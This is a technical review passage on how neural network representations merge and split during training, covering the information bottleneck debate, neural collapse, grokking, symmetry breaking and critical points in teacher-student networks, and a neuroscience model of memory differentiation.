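Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested this prediction in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 paper). They reproduced the compression with the original code, then switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the training examples and so has no sampling noise. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The gradients shifted from a strong average to strong variation even in networks that did not compress at all.

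Changing the activation function made a much bigger difference. When Saxe, Bansal and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, the hidden layers' information about the input only rose during training. Tanh flattens out near −1 and 1. If a unit multiplies a standard normal input by a weight and applies tanh, about 9% of inputs land in the two outermost bins when the weight is 1, and about 87% do when it is 10. As training increases the weight, the activity first spreads over more bins and then collects in those two, so the information rises and later falls towards 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive values keep spreading out as the weight grows.

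The claim about overfitting also failed. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted, while linear networks did not compress, whether they generalised well or badly. In another linear network, 70 of the 100 inputs did not affect the target. The layer's information about those 70 eventually fell, although its total information about the input rose. The network lost this information while fitting the task, not in a separate later phase.

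These experiments refuted the general claim, since networks can learn without compressing and can compress without gradient noise. They are also a good example of how to test a mechanism, because Saxe, Bansal and colleagues removed the supposed cause, gradient noise, and still saw compression. But the experiments do not show that noise never merges representations. Full-batch training removed the noise only in particular small networks, and it still moved the weights in finite steps, which can have their own effects.

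### From compression to clustering

During the paper's peer review, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby objected that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases, according to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021). The critics tried two more estimators and still found no such phases. Another group then used a new estimator on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's example and found both phases.

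Estimates can disagree this much because the exact information in such a network usually doesn't change. Tanh is invertible, and random weights almost never give two inputs exactly the same activations, so the true value in the original experiment stays at 12 bits. Any measured fall depends on the bins. Lorenzen and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks whose activations could take only a limited number of values, which let them calculate the information exactly. On the original task, the output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. Binning therefore doesn't fully explain the original observation, but the critics were right that it depends on the activation function.

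In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) used estimators that adapt to the range of activity and found that compression does not require an activation function that flattens out. The amount of compression varied widely between random starts. It increased significantly with L2 regularisation, a penalty on squared weights that has the same effect as weight decay under ordinary gradient descent. Only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation.

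Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explained that the falling curves had been measuring clustering. They added a little random noise to every hidden unit as part of the network itself. This makes the mutual information meaningful, and roughly equal to the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that can still be told apart despite the noise. On MNIST, a noise level of 0.1 hardly affected performance, with 51 errors on average against 50 without noise. When the information fell during training, it was because inputs of the same class were clustering together.

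In their smallest example, a single tanh unit receives the inputs −3, −1 and 1, which share a label, and 3, which has the other label. Four distinguishable inputs carry 2 bits, but if the first three merge, only 0.81 bits remain. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same clustering in ordinary networks without added noise, and showed that binned information tracks it. Shwartz-Ziv's own thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), acknowledges the conflicting results and says this work clarified the geometry behind compression. Later researchers thus kept the observation that inputs of the same class often merge, but not the claim that gradient noise is the general reason.

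### Neural collapse and weight decay

In the last hidden layer of a classifier, this clustering can end in neural collapse, where the examples of each class converge on their mean and the class means become evenly spread. Zhao and colleagues' transformers approached this state, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described and named in 2020. According to *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026), neural collapse typically emerges after the training error reaches about zero, while the loss is still falling. The network ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

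Let $\mu_c$ be the mean representation of class $c$, $\mu_G$ the average of the $C$ class means, and $N$ the number of examples. A simple measure of how far the classes have merged is the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them:

$$R = \frac{\frac1N\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert h_i-\mu_c\rVert^2}{\frac1C\sum_{c}\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2}.$$

Full collapse means $R = 0$. Like a scaled distance, $R$ can fall when only the class means move apart, so researchers should report the numerator too. $R$ can also stay the same when individual pairs change. In the robin example, with animals and plants as the classes, $R$ is 0.25 at both checkpoints, even though the animals merged and the plants split.

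The simplest theory of collapse treats each last-layer representation as a variable that training can set freely, and penalises its squared length. For two examples of one class with representations $h_1$ and $h_2$ and mean $m$,

$$\lVert h_1\rVert^2 + \lVert h_2\rVert^2 = 2\lVert m\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert^2 .$$

Moving both to $m$ removes the last term. It also can't raise their average loss, because squared error and cross-entropy are both convex in $h$. The penalty therefore merges them. But a real network has to compute $h_1$ and $h_2$ from different inputs with the same weights, a constraint the theory leaves out.

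Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues removed this simplification in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2025). Their proof covers networks that end in several linear layers. Weight decay balances neighbouring layers, so each linear layer amplifies a direction about as strongly as the next does. A layer therefore can't preserve within-class differences that the next layer discards.

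The two-point theory shows why balance matters. There, a same-target pair stopped short of a full merger when the encoder's gain started out larger than the decoder's. In a network with only two weights, these gains are $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$, and with infinitely small steps their difference never changes. Weight decay also multiplies both weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, so the difference shrinks by a factor of $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, it halves about every 6,900 steps. Weight decay can thus finish a merger long after the loss looks flat. (It can also affect when units separate, as the next section explains.)

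Collapse can also happen without weight decay. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that, in the networks it studies, the spread within classes must be small wherever both the loss and its gradient are small. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that two-layer ReLU networks collapse even when trained with infinitely small steps and without noise or weight decay, provided that inputs from the same class point in broadly similar directions and inputs from different classes do not. This agrees with the earlier result that a shared target can be enough to merge representations.

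### Grokking

Collapse is a property of the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee that new examples will cluster the same way. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves a bound on how much the spread within a class can differ between the training data and the whole population. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of training examples in the class. Because collapse can continue after the training loss has converged, the paper proposes it as an explanation for grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

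The best-understood case of grokking is a more elaborate reorganisation. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, $a$ and $b$, modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The trained network places the numbers on circles, using sines and cosines at a few frequencies. For a frequency $w$, it combines them with identities such as

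$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

It then scores each possible answer $c$ by the sum of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over these frequencies, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. This is the Fourier algorithm. Pairs with the same sum, such as 3 + 4 and 2 + 5, have the same values of $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, so their representations merge in these directions.

Nanda and colleagues tracked the algorithm by deleting either the key frequencies or everything else from the network's computation. They found three phases:

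| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The network fits the training pairs without the key frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The Fourier algorithm develops, but performance on new pairs stays poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade, and performance on new pairs improves suddenly |

The reorganisation was gradual, although the improvement in behaviour was sudden. Nanda and colleagues gave weight decay a central role in their explanation. The Fourier algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation to reach the same training loss, so weight decay favours it and later removes what is left of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or another regulariser, their networks did not grok.

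Later experiments showed that grokking can happen without weight decay. In *Grokking Modular Arithmetic* (2023), Gromov obtained it in two-layer networks with ordinary gradient descent, squared error and no regularisation, and found periodic features there too. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues also produced it without weight decay, on a different task, in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2024). They attribute the delay to the network starting in a lazy regime, where it fits the training data while its features barely change, and only later learning features that generalise.

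In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues explained why removing weight decay had stopped grokking in earlier experiments. A network that already fits its data can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss just by enlarging its output scores. With two possible answers and 32-bit arithmetic, the computer rounds the probability of the right answer to exactly 1 once its score leads by about 17. The gradient for that example is then zero, and learning stops. When the team replaced the function that turns scores into probabilities with one that avoids these rounding errors, networks grokked without any regularisation.

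If a network fails to grok without weight decay, the cause could therefore be the missing pressure towards small weights, or scores that grew until rounding stopped the training. Nanda and colleagues' account of the cleanup may still be right for their network, since weight decay can speed up a reorganisation that doesn't require it.

### How noise and step size can act like a force

The two-weight network also shows how noise can merge representations. If $e$ is the error on the current example, a gradient step changes the difference between the gains exactly as follows:

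$$w_1^2 - w_2^2 \;\longrightarrow\; \left(1-\eta^2e^2x^2\right)\left(w_1^2-w_2^2\right).$$

With finite steps, the $\eta^2$ term shrinks the difference as long as there is any error. On clean data the error disappears once the network fits, and the shrinking stops. Random noise in the targets keeps the error from disappearing, so the difference continues to shrink. With $\eta = 0.1$, $x = 1$ and a typical error of 0.1, it halves about every 6,900 steps, the same rate as under the weight decay above.

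Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, proved that this effect can move a very wide network out of the lazy regime. They added random noise of size $\sigma$ to the target at every step. The noise made the second layer's weights oscillate, which gradually shrank the first layer's weights. The network left the lazy regime after a time proportional to $1/(\sigma^2\eta^2)$, so halving the noise makes this take four times as long. The theorem is about weights, not distances between inputs, but it shows how noise could indirectly cause mergers, because representations can change much more in the rich regime.

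A more general theory comes from Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*. Gradient descent with finite steps does not exactly follow the downhill path of its loss. To a first approximation, it follows the path of a modified loss instead:

$$F = \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\ell]$ is the average loss, $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\gamma$ sets the strength of weight decay and $g$ is the gradient on a random batch. Many settings of the weights can have the same loss but different typical gradient sizes, and the last term favours settings where the gradients are typically small. Ziyin and colleagues call this pull an entropic force, by analogy with physics.

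The entropic force and weight decay both equalise the gains in the two-weight network, but with several features they can favour different representations. Suppose that two linear networks learn to output the same two features, each with variance 1, but the second network receives the first feature multiplied by 4. It must then multiply that feature by $v = 1/4$, and the feature's input variance is $s = 16$. If the label noise is equal for both outputs, the entropic force gives each feature a hidden variance proportional to $v\sqrt{s}$, which is 1 for both features in both networks. Weight decay makes it proportional to $vs$, which is 4 for the enlarged feature and 1 for the rest. Of the two, only the entropic force gives both networks the same representation, up to overall scale and rotation.

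Ziyin and colleagues proved this for deep linear networks with noisy labels. Without weight decay, at the lowest point of $F$ and in the limit of small steps, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other up to scale and rotation, even if the two receive different invertible transformations of the data. This no longer holds with weight decay alone, because weight decay selects one arrangement for each version of the data, and the arrangements can differ between versions. This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding that the smallest possible weights fix every pairwise similarity, since their result is about a single dataset.

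The experiments partly support the theory. Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on MNIST, using a random matrix to transform the second network's images. They report that all pairs of layers aligned, in both linear and tanh networks. In two-layer ReLU networks, alignment did not depend on batch size but disappeared under large weight decay.

However, large weight decay can also stop a network from fitting its task, which might reduce alignment for a different reason. Alignment didn't depend on batch size, which agrees with the theory because larger batches weaken the entropic force without changing which solution it favours. For the same reason, this result doesn't show that the force caused the alignment. A more direct test would be to train both networks with full batches and much smaller steps for the same total training time (number of steps multiplied by step size).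 The entropic force would then be almost absent, and the final representations should depend on the initial weights.

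## Is there a critical point at which units or features separate?

Units that have merged can be hard to separate again, because identical units receive identical gradients. In practice, random initial weights make any two units slightly different, and this difference has to grow for the units to specialise, or do different jobs. Physicists call this process symmetry breaking, because units that were interchangeable become distinct.

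The state in which the units are alike may be unstable from the start, so that any difference between them grows, though it can take a long time to become visible. Alternatively, there may be a critical point, where small differences shrink until some quantity reaches a critical value and grow afterwards. A plot of the distances between units over training can look the same in both cases.

### A plateau without a critical point

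In 1995, Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* analysed how hidden units specialise in a soft committee machine, a two-layer network whose output is the sum of its hidden units' activations, $\sum_i g(J_i\cdot x)$, where $g$ is a smooth S-shaped function. Training changes only the weight vectors $J_i$. A "student" soft committee machine is trained on random inputs labelled by a fixed "teacher" soft committee machine, whose weight vectors $B_n$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The overlap $J_i\cdot B_n$ measures how closely student unit $i$ resembles teacher unit $n$. When the inputs have very many dimensions, the overlaps follow exact equations.

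With three units in each network, the student quickly reached a state in which every student unit resembled all three teacher units equally. For $K$ units and a small learning rate, each overlap in this state is

$$R^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}},$$

or 0.26 for three units. The student's weight vectors are then identical, and three copies of one unit can't reproduce three different units, so the error stays on a plateau at 0.0203.

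This state is a saddle. If a student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises slightly and its other overlaps fall to compensate, the error hardly changes, but the difference grows in proportion to $e^{\eta t/\tau}$. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs, and

$$\tau = \frac{\pi}{2K}\,(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}.$$

For three units, $\tau$ is 21.7, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the difference grows tenfold each time $t$ increases by about 500. Saad and Solla started with overlaps below $10^{-12}$, so the difference needed more than eleven tenfold increases to become noticeable. With 10,000 inputs, random weights would typically give overlaps of around 0.01, and one or two increases would be enough.

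Eventually each student unit matched a different teacher unit, and the error fell towards zero. No critical point was involved, because the symmetric state was unstable throughout the plateau. The differences between student units were growing during that time, and the error began to fall only when they became large enough to affect it noticeably.

The length of the plateau also depends on the training rule. Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's units are more alike. Natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step for how strongly the weights affect the output, had no plateaus in the limit of small learning rates.

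In wide networks, the time before units specialise grows steeply with the number of units. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, studied student and teacher networks with $k$ hidden units and a number of inputs proportional to $k$. The student's units first learn a quadratic approximation of the teacher together, and at this stage no student unit closely resembles any one teacher unit. The time until many student units specialise grows as $k^r/(\log k)^{r-2}$, where $r$ is the lowest degree above two in a particular polynomial expansion of the activation function. If $r = 3$, specialisation takes about seven times as long with 2,000 units as with 1,000.

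### Critical amounts of data

The soft committee machine does have a critical point when the amount of data varies instead of the training time. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) calculates which state the network settles into after long, noisy training on a fixed set of examples. The amount of data, $\alpha$, is the number of examples per weight divided by the noise level. In a network with two hidden units, the units stay unspecialised below $\alpha \approx 23.7$, and above it their specialisation grows continuously, in proportion to $\sqrt{\alpha - 23.7}$.

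Networks with three or more units specialise abruptly instead. With five units, a specialised solution first exists at $\alpha \approx 44.3$ and becomes the preferred one at 46.6, but the unspecialised solution remains locally stable until 62.8. Between 46.6 and 62.8, a network can stay stuck in the unspecialised solution even though the specialised one is better.

These results are for S-shaped activation functions. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, calculated that ReLU networks with many units specialise continuously, starting at about 0.57 examples per weight when there is no noise. But *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) reports a sudden jump for ReLU networks under low noise, so it is unsettled whether ReLU units separate gradually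 or abruptly.

All these critical points are properties of the networks themselves, but they separate networks trained on different amounts of data, so a single training run on a fixed dataset doesn't cross them.

### Memories that split in sequence

A network with many units can break its symmetry in stages. Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023) studied a network whose hidden units are easy to inspect in *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*. Each unit's incoming weights form an image the same size as the input, called a memory. The network compares an image $\sigma$ with a memory $M$ by computing $\max(0, M\cdot\sigma/T)^n$. When the power $n$ is high, a memory responds almost only to images that closely resemble it. A higher "temperature" $T$ weakens every match.

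Boukacem and colleagues trained 100 memories on 200 handwritten digits. With $n = 30$, all the memories first came to look like the same 1. By about epoch 900 they had become a mixture of digits, typically 1 and 9, and then they split into two groups. One group went back to looking like a 1, and the other became a mixture of 4, 7 and 9 that later split again. The memories that ended up as 3s and 5s were identical until about epoch 1,800. Memories for the same digit became distinct only near the end. The order of the splits was similar from run to run. With $n = 3$, the memories became mixtures of many digits and did not split in clear steps.

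The mixtures are saddles, where the memories come to rest before they separate. To study one split, Boukacem and colleagues reduced the network to two memories and two digits and calculated the positions of these saddles. At low $n$ there are two, each resembling one of the digits. At intermediate $n$ there is only one, an even mixture of the digits, and at higher $n$ there are two again. The saddles appear and disappear at critical values of $n$, but $n$ stays fixed during training, so these values determine which saddle a run reaches, not when its memories split.

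Changing the temperature gave more direct evidence about the splits. With $n = 25$, as the temperature rose above about 0.85 (on a scale where 1 is roughly how well a picture matches itself), the network lost its memories of particular digits. The 0s and 2s disappeared first, then 3 and 8, then 5 and 6, and then 4, 7 and 9, until only 1s were left. A successful run learned them in essentially the reverse order. Boukacem and colleagues conclude that the memories get stuck at saddles they would otherwise leave. This could happen because each split has a critical temperature, or because the memories escape too slowly to leave before training stops.

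### A critical precision for a probe

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a way to calculate a critical point during a single training run, using only the hidden states. (This is not the Yang who studied parallel directions.) The method fits a Gaussian mixture model to the hidden states $z$ as a probe, describing them as $K$ round clouds with centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$. All the clouds have the same precision $\beta$, which is one divided by their variance, so a higher precision means smaller clouds. The probe is passive, meaning that it learns from the hidden states but its gradients never reach the network.

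Suppose all the centres start at the mean of the hidden states, so each point is shared equally among the clouds. One centre then moves a small distance $\varepsilon$ along a direction in which the hidden states have variance $\sigma^2$, and another moves the same distance the other way. Each cloud gets a larger share of the points on its own side, which moves the weighted average of its points by $\beta\sigma^2\varepsilon$. Training pulls each centre towards that average. If $\beta\sigma^2$ is less than 1, the average has moved less than the centre, so the centre moves back towards the mean. If $\beta\sigma^2$ is greater than 1, the average has moved further than the centre, so the centre keeps moving away from the mean.

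Yang derives the same condition from the curvature of the probe's loss, which is $(\beta/K)(1-\beta\sigma^2)$ for such a movement. As $\beta$ rises, the curvature first becomes negative in the direction with the largest variance. That variance is the largest eigenvalue of the hidden states' covariance matrix, so the critical precision is

$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}(\mathrm{Cov}(z))}.$$

If the largest eigenvalue is 4, the critical precision is 0.25. At $\beta = 0.2$, moving a centre by 0.1 moves its average by only 0.08, so the centre returns. At $\beta = 0.3$, the same move shifts the average by 0.12, so the centres separate.

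Near the critical value, the separation follows the pitchfork equation,

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (\beta-\beta_c)\,\varepsilon - b\,\varepsilon^3 + \text{noise},$$

where $b$ is a positive constant. Below $\beta_c$, the only stable solution is $\varepsilon = 0$. Above it, zero is unstable and there are two stable solutions, $\pm\sqrt{(\beta-\beta_c)/b}$, which form the outer prongs of a fork when plotted against $\beta$. Small initial differences and noise determine which way each centre goes. Growth is slow just above the critical value. With $\beta_c = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.29$ and $b = 1$, the separation eventually reaches 0.2, but a tiny difference needs about 58 units of time to grow tenfold.

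The equation also describes merging, since lowering $\beta$ brings the centres back together. In Yang's tests on artificial data, the centres merged within 4% of the predicted value of $\beta$. As $\beta$ rose, they separated visibly only about 30% above that value, because the difference between them took time to grow.

During training, $\beta$ rises as the probe learns, and $\beta_c$ falls if the hidden states spread out. Yang therefore tracks the ratio $\beta/\beta_c$ and treats the moment it passes 1 as when the network's representations first allow separate clusters.

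### The delay in grokking

Yang tested this on grokking, or delayed generalisation, in a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 97. The ratio passed 1 after about 37 steps, but the network generalised thousands of steps later. The delay depended strongly on weight decay, with three runs at each setting:

| Weight decay | Average steps until generalisation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 |
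| 0.5 | 22,433 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 |
| 0 | none in 50,000 steps |

Across the six positive settings, the delay was roughly proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23, so halving the weight decay made the delay about 2.3 times as long. Yang's explanation is that the crossing makes the old arrangement unstable, and weight decay then drives the network out of it.

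The runs without weight decay are weaker evidence than they seem. Yang stopped them at 50,000 steps, a cutoff at which runs with weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 would typically have counted as failures too. Rounding errors can also stop grokking without weight decay, as explained in the previous section. The exponent is a fit to the results, since the pitchfork equation does not include weight decay and Yang had to add a separate term for it.

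The crossing came at almost the same step whether or not a run later generalised. It might be a precondition for grokking, but it can't explain why only some runs grokked.

A larger problem is that the critical point comes from the probe. The equation describes the probe's centres, and the precision $\beta$ is not a property of the network. When Yang varied the number of centres from 2 to 50, the network generalised at step 8,500 every time, because the probe does not affect the network.

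The probe would also cross its critical point on almost any data. While its centres coincide, the best-fitting precision is one divided by the average variance over all directions. This is higher than $\beta_c$ whenever some directions vary more than others, even if the hidden states form a single elongated cloud, so a probe that starts with a low enough precision will usually cross eventually. General growth in activity can make it cross earlier, because doubling every activation cuts $\beta_c$ to a quarter. Yang's control illustrates the difference between crossing and finding clusters. On one round cloud, the centres separated about 1/27 as far as on two clusters at the same ratio, and in a random direction.

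Language models present the opposite problem. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the largest variance was about 380 times the average, so the ratio was already above 1 when the probe started, and Yang saw no crossing.

### Early winners among dictionary features

Yang trained sparse autoencoders with 2,048 features on that layer to observe a crossing. For each feature, Yang took the 100 words or word fragments that activated it most and calculated the feature's purity, the share of them that belonged to their most common part of speech. A feature unrelated to part of speech would score about 0.22.

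Yang ranked the features by purity after 1,000 of the 20,000 training steps. The features in the top tenth of that ranking finished training with an average purity of 0.82, and those in the bottom tenth with 0.47. Yang calls this a feature lottery, because small random differences early on seem to influence which features become easy to interpret. Word frequency doesn't explain the result, since the rank correlation between early and final purity was 0.41 overall and between 0.37 and 0.51 within groups of features that responded to words of similar frequency.

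But the language model was frozen, so none of its representations split or merged. The experiment shows how an autoencoder divides up a fixed set of activations. The autoencoder is not a Gaussian mixture, so the derivation of the critical precision does not directly apply to it.

Early purity could also predict final purity without any critical point, because features change gradually. The rank correlation between purity at a given step and final purity was 0.03 at step 46, 0.16 at step 261 (where Yang places the onset), 0.41 at step 1,000 and 0.88 at step 10,000. Much of the final order emerged well after the supposed draw. The theory predicts a positive correlation but not its size.

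### A critical point in the network's own loss

Researchers need to examine a network's loss to show that the network itself passes a critical point. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) gives conditions for a pitchfork bifurcation in the loss. As some parameter changes, the curvature of the loss at an existing solution must pass through zero along one direction, and reversing that direction must leave the loss unchanged.

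The linear network that learned about the canary, the salmon, the oak and the rose can meet these conditions if we add weight decay of strength $\lambda$. For a mode of strength $s$ in the data, the strength $c$ of each layer then follows

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = (s-\lambda)\,c - c^3,$$

with time in units of $\tau$, the network's time constant. This is a pitchfork equation for the network's own weights. The mode that separates the canary from the salmon has a strength of 1. At $\lambda = 1.2$, any difference between the two shrinks until they share one hidden representation. At $\lambda = 0.9$, their squared distance settles at 0.2. The distinction between animals and plants, with a strength of 1.73, survives in both cases. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise uses a penalty on squared weights as the control parameter for a cascade of transitions.

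These critical values also distinguish different training runs. Without weight decay, $c = 0$ is unstable for every mode from the first step, so the canary and the salmon separate only through slow growth.

To find a critical point within one run, researchers would need checkpoints from before and after the proposed moment. At each checkpoint, they could push two units or representations slightly apart and continue training. If the network passes a critical point, the gap should shrink after the earlier push and grow after the later one, and the relevant curvature of the loss should change sign in between. On Saad and Solla's plateau, the gap would grow after both pushes. In Yang's account of the grokking network, the crossing happens near step 37, so a small push towards the final arrangement should fade if made at step 20 and grow if made at step 60.

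## Can joint activation, rather than a shared target, decide whether memories merge or split?

Brain imaging sometimes shows that two memories leading to the same answer become less alike, although they should become more alike if learning merges inputs that share a target. Some memory researchers explain this with their nonmonotonic plasticity hypothesis, whose learning rule uses neither targets nor errors. Under this hypothesis, whether two memories merge or split depends on how active one becomes while a person is viewing or recalling the other.

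### Similar scenes with the same face

*Experience-dependent hippocampal pattern differentiation prevents interference during subsequent learning* (Favila, Chanales and Kuhl, 2016) gives a clear example. Eighteen participants learned which face went with each of 48 photographs. The photographs came in pairs of similar scenes, such as two castles. In half of the pairs, both scenes went with the same face, and in the other half, each scene went with a different face. Participants also saw 12 pairs that were not matched with any faces.

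The next day, participants viewed all the scenes in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood-oxygen changes that accompany neural activity. For each pair, Favila and colleagues took the correlation between the two scenes' activity patterns and subtracted their average correlation with scenes from other pairs. A score of zero means the patterns for two castles are no more alike than those for unrelated scenes.

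In the hippocampus, a region essential for remembering events, the score was positive for pairs without faces and close to zero for pairs with different faces. For pairs with the same face it was negative (P = 0.021), so these scenes had become less alike than unrelated ones. Scores in two visual regions did not depend on what participants had learned. When participants later learned to link each scene with an object, they made fewer mix-ups on pairs with lower hippocampal scores.

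The difference between the same-face and different-face scores was only marginally significant (P = 0.087), and the scores fell partly because unrelated scenes became more alike. But *A neural network model of differentiation and integration of competing memories* (Ritvo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) cites ten studies, including this one, in which items with more in common had less similar patterns in the hippocampus.

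### A U-shaped rule

In Hebbian learning, the classic theory of how connections between neurons change, the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. Under the nonmonotonic plasticity hypothesis, the relationship is instead U-shaped. Little joint activity leaves a connection unchanged, moderate joint activity weakens it, and strong joint activity strengthens it. Ritvo and colleagues point to recordings from neurons in which moderate electrical excitation weakened connections and stronger excitation strengthened them.

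In their model, the joint activity of units $i$ and $j$ is the product of their average activities during a trial, $\kappa = \mu_i\mu_j$. The connection between them then changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = r\,f(\kappa),$$

where $r$ is the learning rate and $f$ is the U-shaped function. For connections within the hidden layer in one simulation, $f$ is zero up to $\kappa = 0.15$, negative from there to 0.4, and positive above 0.4. The weakening is greatest at 0.24.

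### A network without targets

The model has four layers. The item layer has one unit for each of two memories, A and B, and the category layer has a unit they share. The hidden layer holds their representations, and the output layer represents something associated with them, such as a face or a colour. Activity flows in both directions between layers, so it can pass from A's hidden units to a shared face and then to B's hidden units.

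Ritvo and colleagues set the important connections by hand, usually to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of training these memories into the network. This let them control exactly how much A and B overlapped. Each memory has six hidden units, and A and B may share some of them.

A trial presents one memory for 200 time steps. Inhibition normally limits activity to six hidden units, or up to ten if several receive almost equal input. Late in the trial, inhibition rises and then dips below its usual level. During the dip, units of the other memory, the competitor, can become active. The weights change at the end of the trial, and the network never receives a correct answer.

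Suppose that A uses hidden units 1 to 6 and B uses units 5 to 10, so they share units 5 and 6. The network is shown A, whose six units have an average activity of 0.9. The result depends on the activity of B's four other units:

| Activity of units 7–10 | Joint activity with A's units | Joint activity with each other | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09, no change | 0.01, no change | A and B stay as they are |
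| 0.3 | 0.27, weakened | 0.09, no change | A and B split |
| 0.5 | 0.45, strengthened | 0.25, weakened | B takes over A's representation |
| 0.7 | 0.63, strengthened | 0.49, strengthened | A and B merge |

At 0.3, units 7 to 10 lose their connections to the shared units but keep their connections to one another. When the network is next shown B, units 7 to 10 become active and units 5 and 6 do not. The layer has room for two more active units, so two new ones, say 11 and 12, become active as well. A and B now have no units in common. If each unit is either on or off, the distance between the two representations has grown from 2.8 to 3.5.

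At 0.7, all the connections among the ten units grow stronger. Showing the network either memory then activates all ten, and the distance falls to zero. Both cases started with the same overlap, and neither memory had a target. The cases differed only in how active B became while the network processed A.

### Three experiments in one model

Ritvo and colleagues first simulated an experiment by Chanales and colleagues (2021) that tested memory for colour. Participants studied pairs of objects that differed only in colour and learned to associate each object with a different face. When the two colours were 48 or 72 degrees apart on a colour wheel, participants recalled them accurately. At 24 degrees, they remembered the colours as more different than they were, and at 6 degrees this exaggeration disappeared.

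In their model, Ritvo and colleagues represented more similar colours by giving A and B more shared hidden units. With zero or one shared unit, the recalled colours did not change. With two they moved apart, and with three to five they moved closer together. In the experiment, the recalled colours never moved closer together, even at 6 degrees. Ritvo and colleagues suggest that such similar colours had no room to converge. This is plausible, but the experiment still does not support the merging half of the curve.

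Their second simulation addressed the result of Favila and colleagues. Two of the six hidden units were common to both scenes, and the conditions differed only in whether the scenes led to the same face unit. When the scenes led to different faces, the competitor was too inactive for anything to change. When they led to the same face, activity could also reach the competitor through the shared face unit. This raised the competitor's activity into the moderate range, so the scenes split. In this account, a shared target matters only because it increases joint activity, and a slightly greater increase could have merged the scenes instead.

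In the experiment, pairs with different faces had lower scores than pairs without faces, which suggests that learning had changed them too. The simulation did not reproduce this part of the result, although Ritvo and colleagues obtained some splitting in the different-face condition with another set of parameters.

In the third experiment, by Schlichting and colleagues (2015), participants learned to associate two unrelated objects, A and B, with a third object, X. They either studied all the A–X trials before any B–X trials (blocked) or alternated between them (interleaved). In the right anterior hippocampus, A and B merged after blocked learning and split after interleaved learning. In other regions, they split in both conditions or merged in both.

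The model represents the extra early practice in the blocked condition by a stronger connection between A and X, 0.999 instead of 0.8. When B is shown, more activity then flows through X to A. Ritvo and colleagues also varied how far inhibition rose and fell, to imitate brain regions in which competitors become active more or less easily:

| Size of the swing in inhibition | Interleaved | Blocked |
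|---|---|---|
| 0.0525 | no split | split |
| 0.0623 | split | merge |
| 0.09 | merge | merge |

Each change that makes the competitor more active moves the network further along the same curve. But the table also shows that the model can easily fit opposite results. Changing one parameter by less than 0.01 turned a merger into a split, and nobody knows which value corresponds to a given brain region. Another set of parameters made the memories split in both conditions, as they did in some brain regions.

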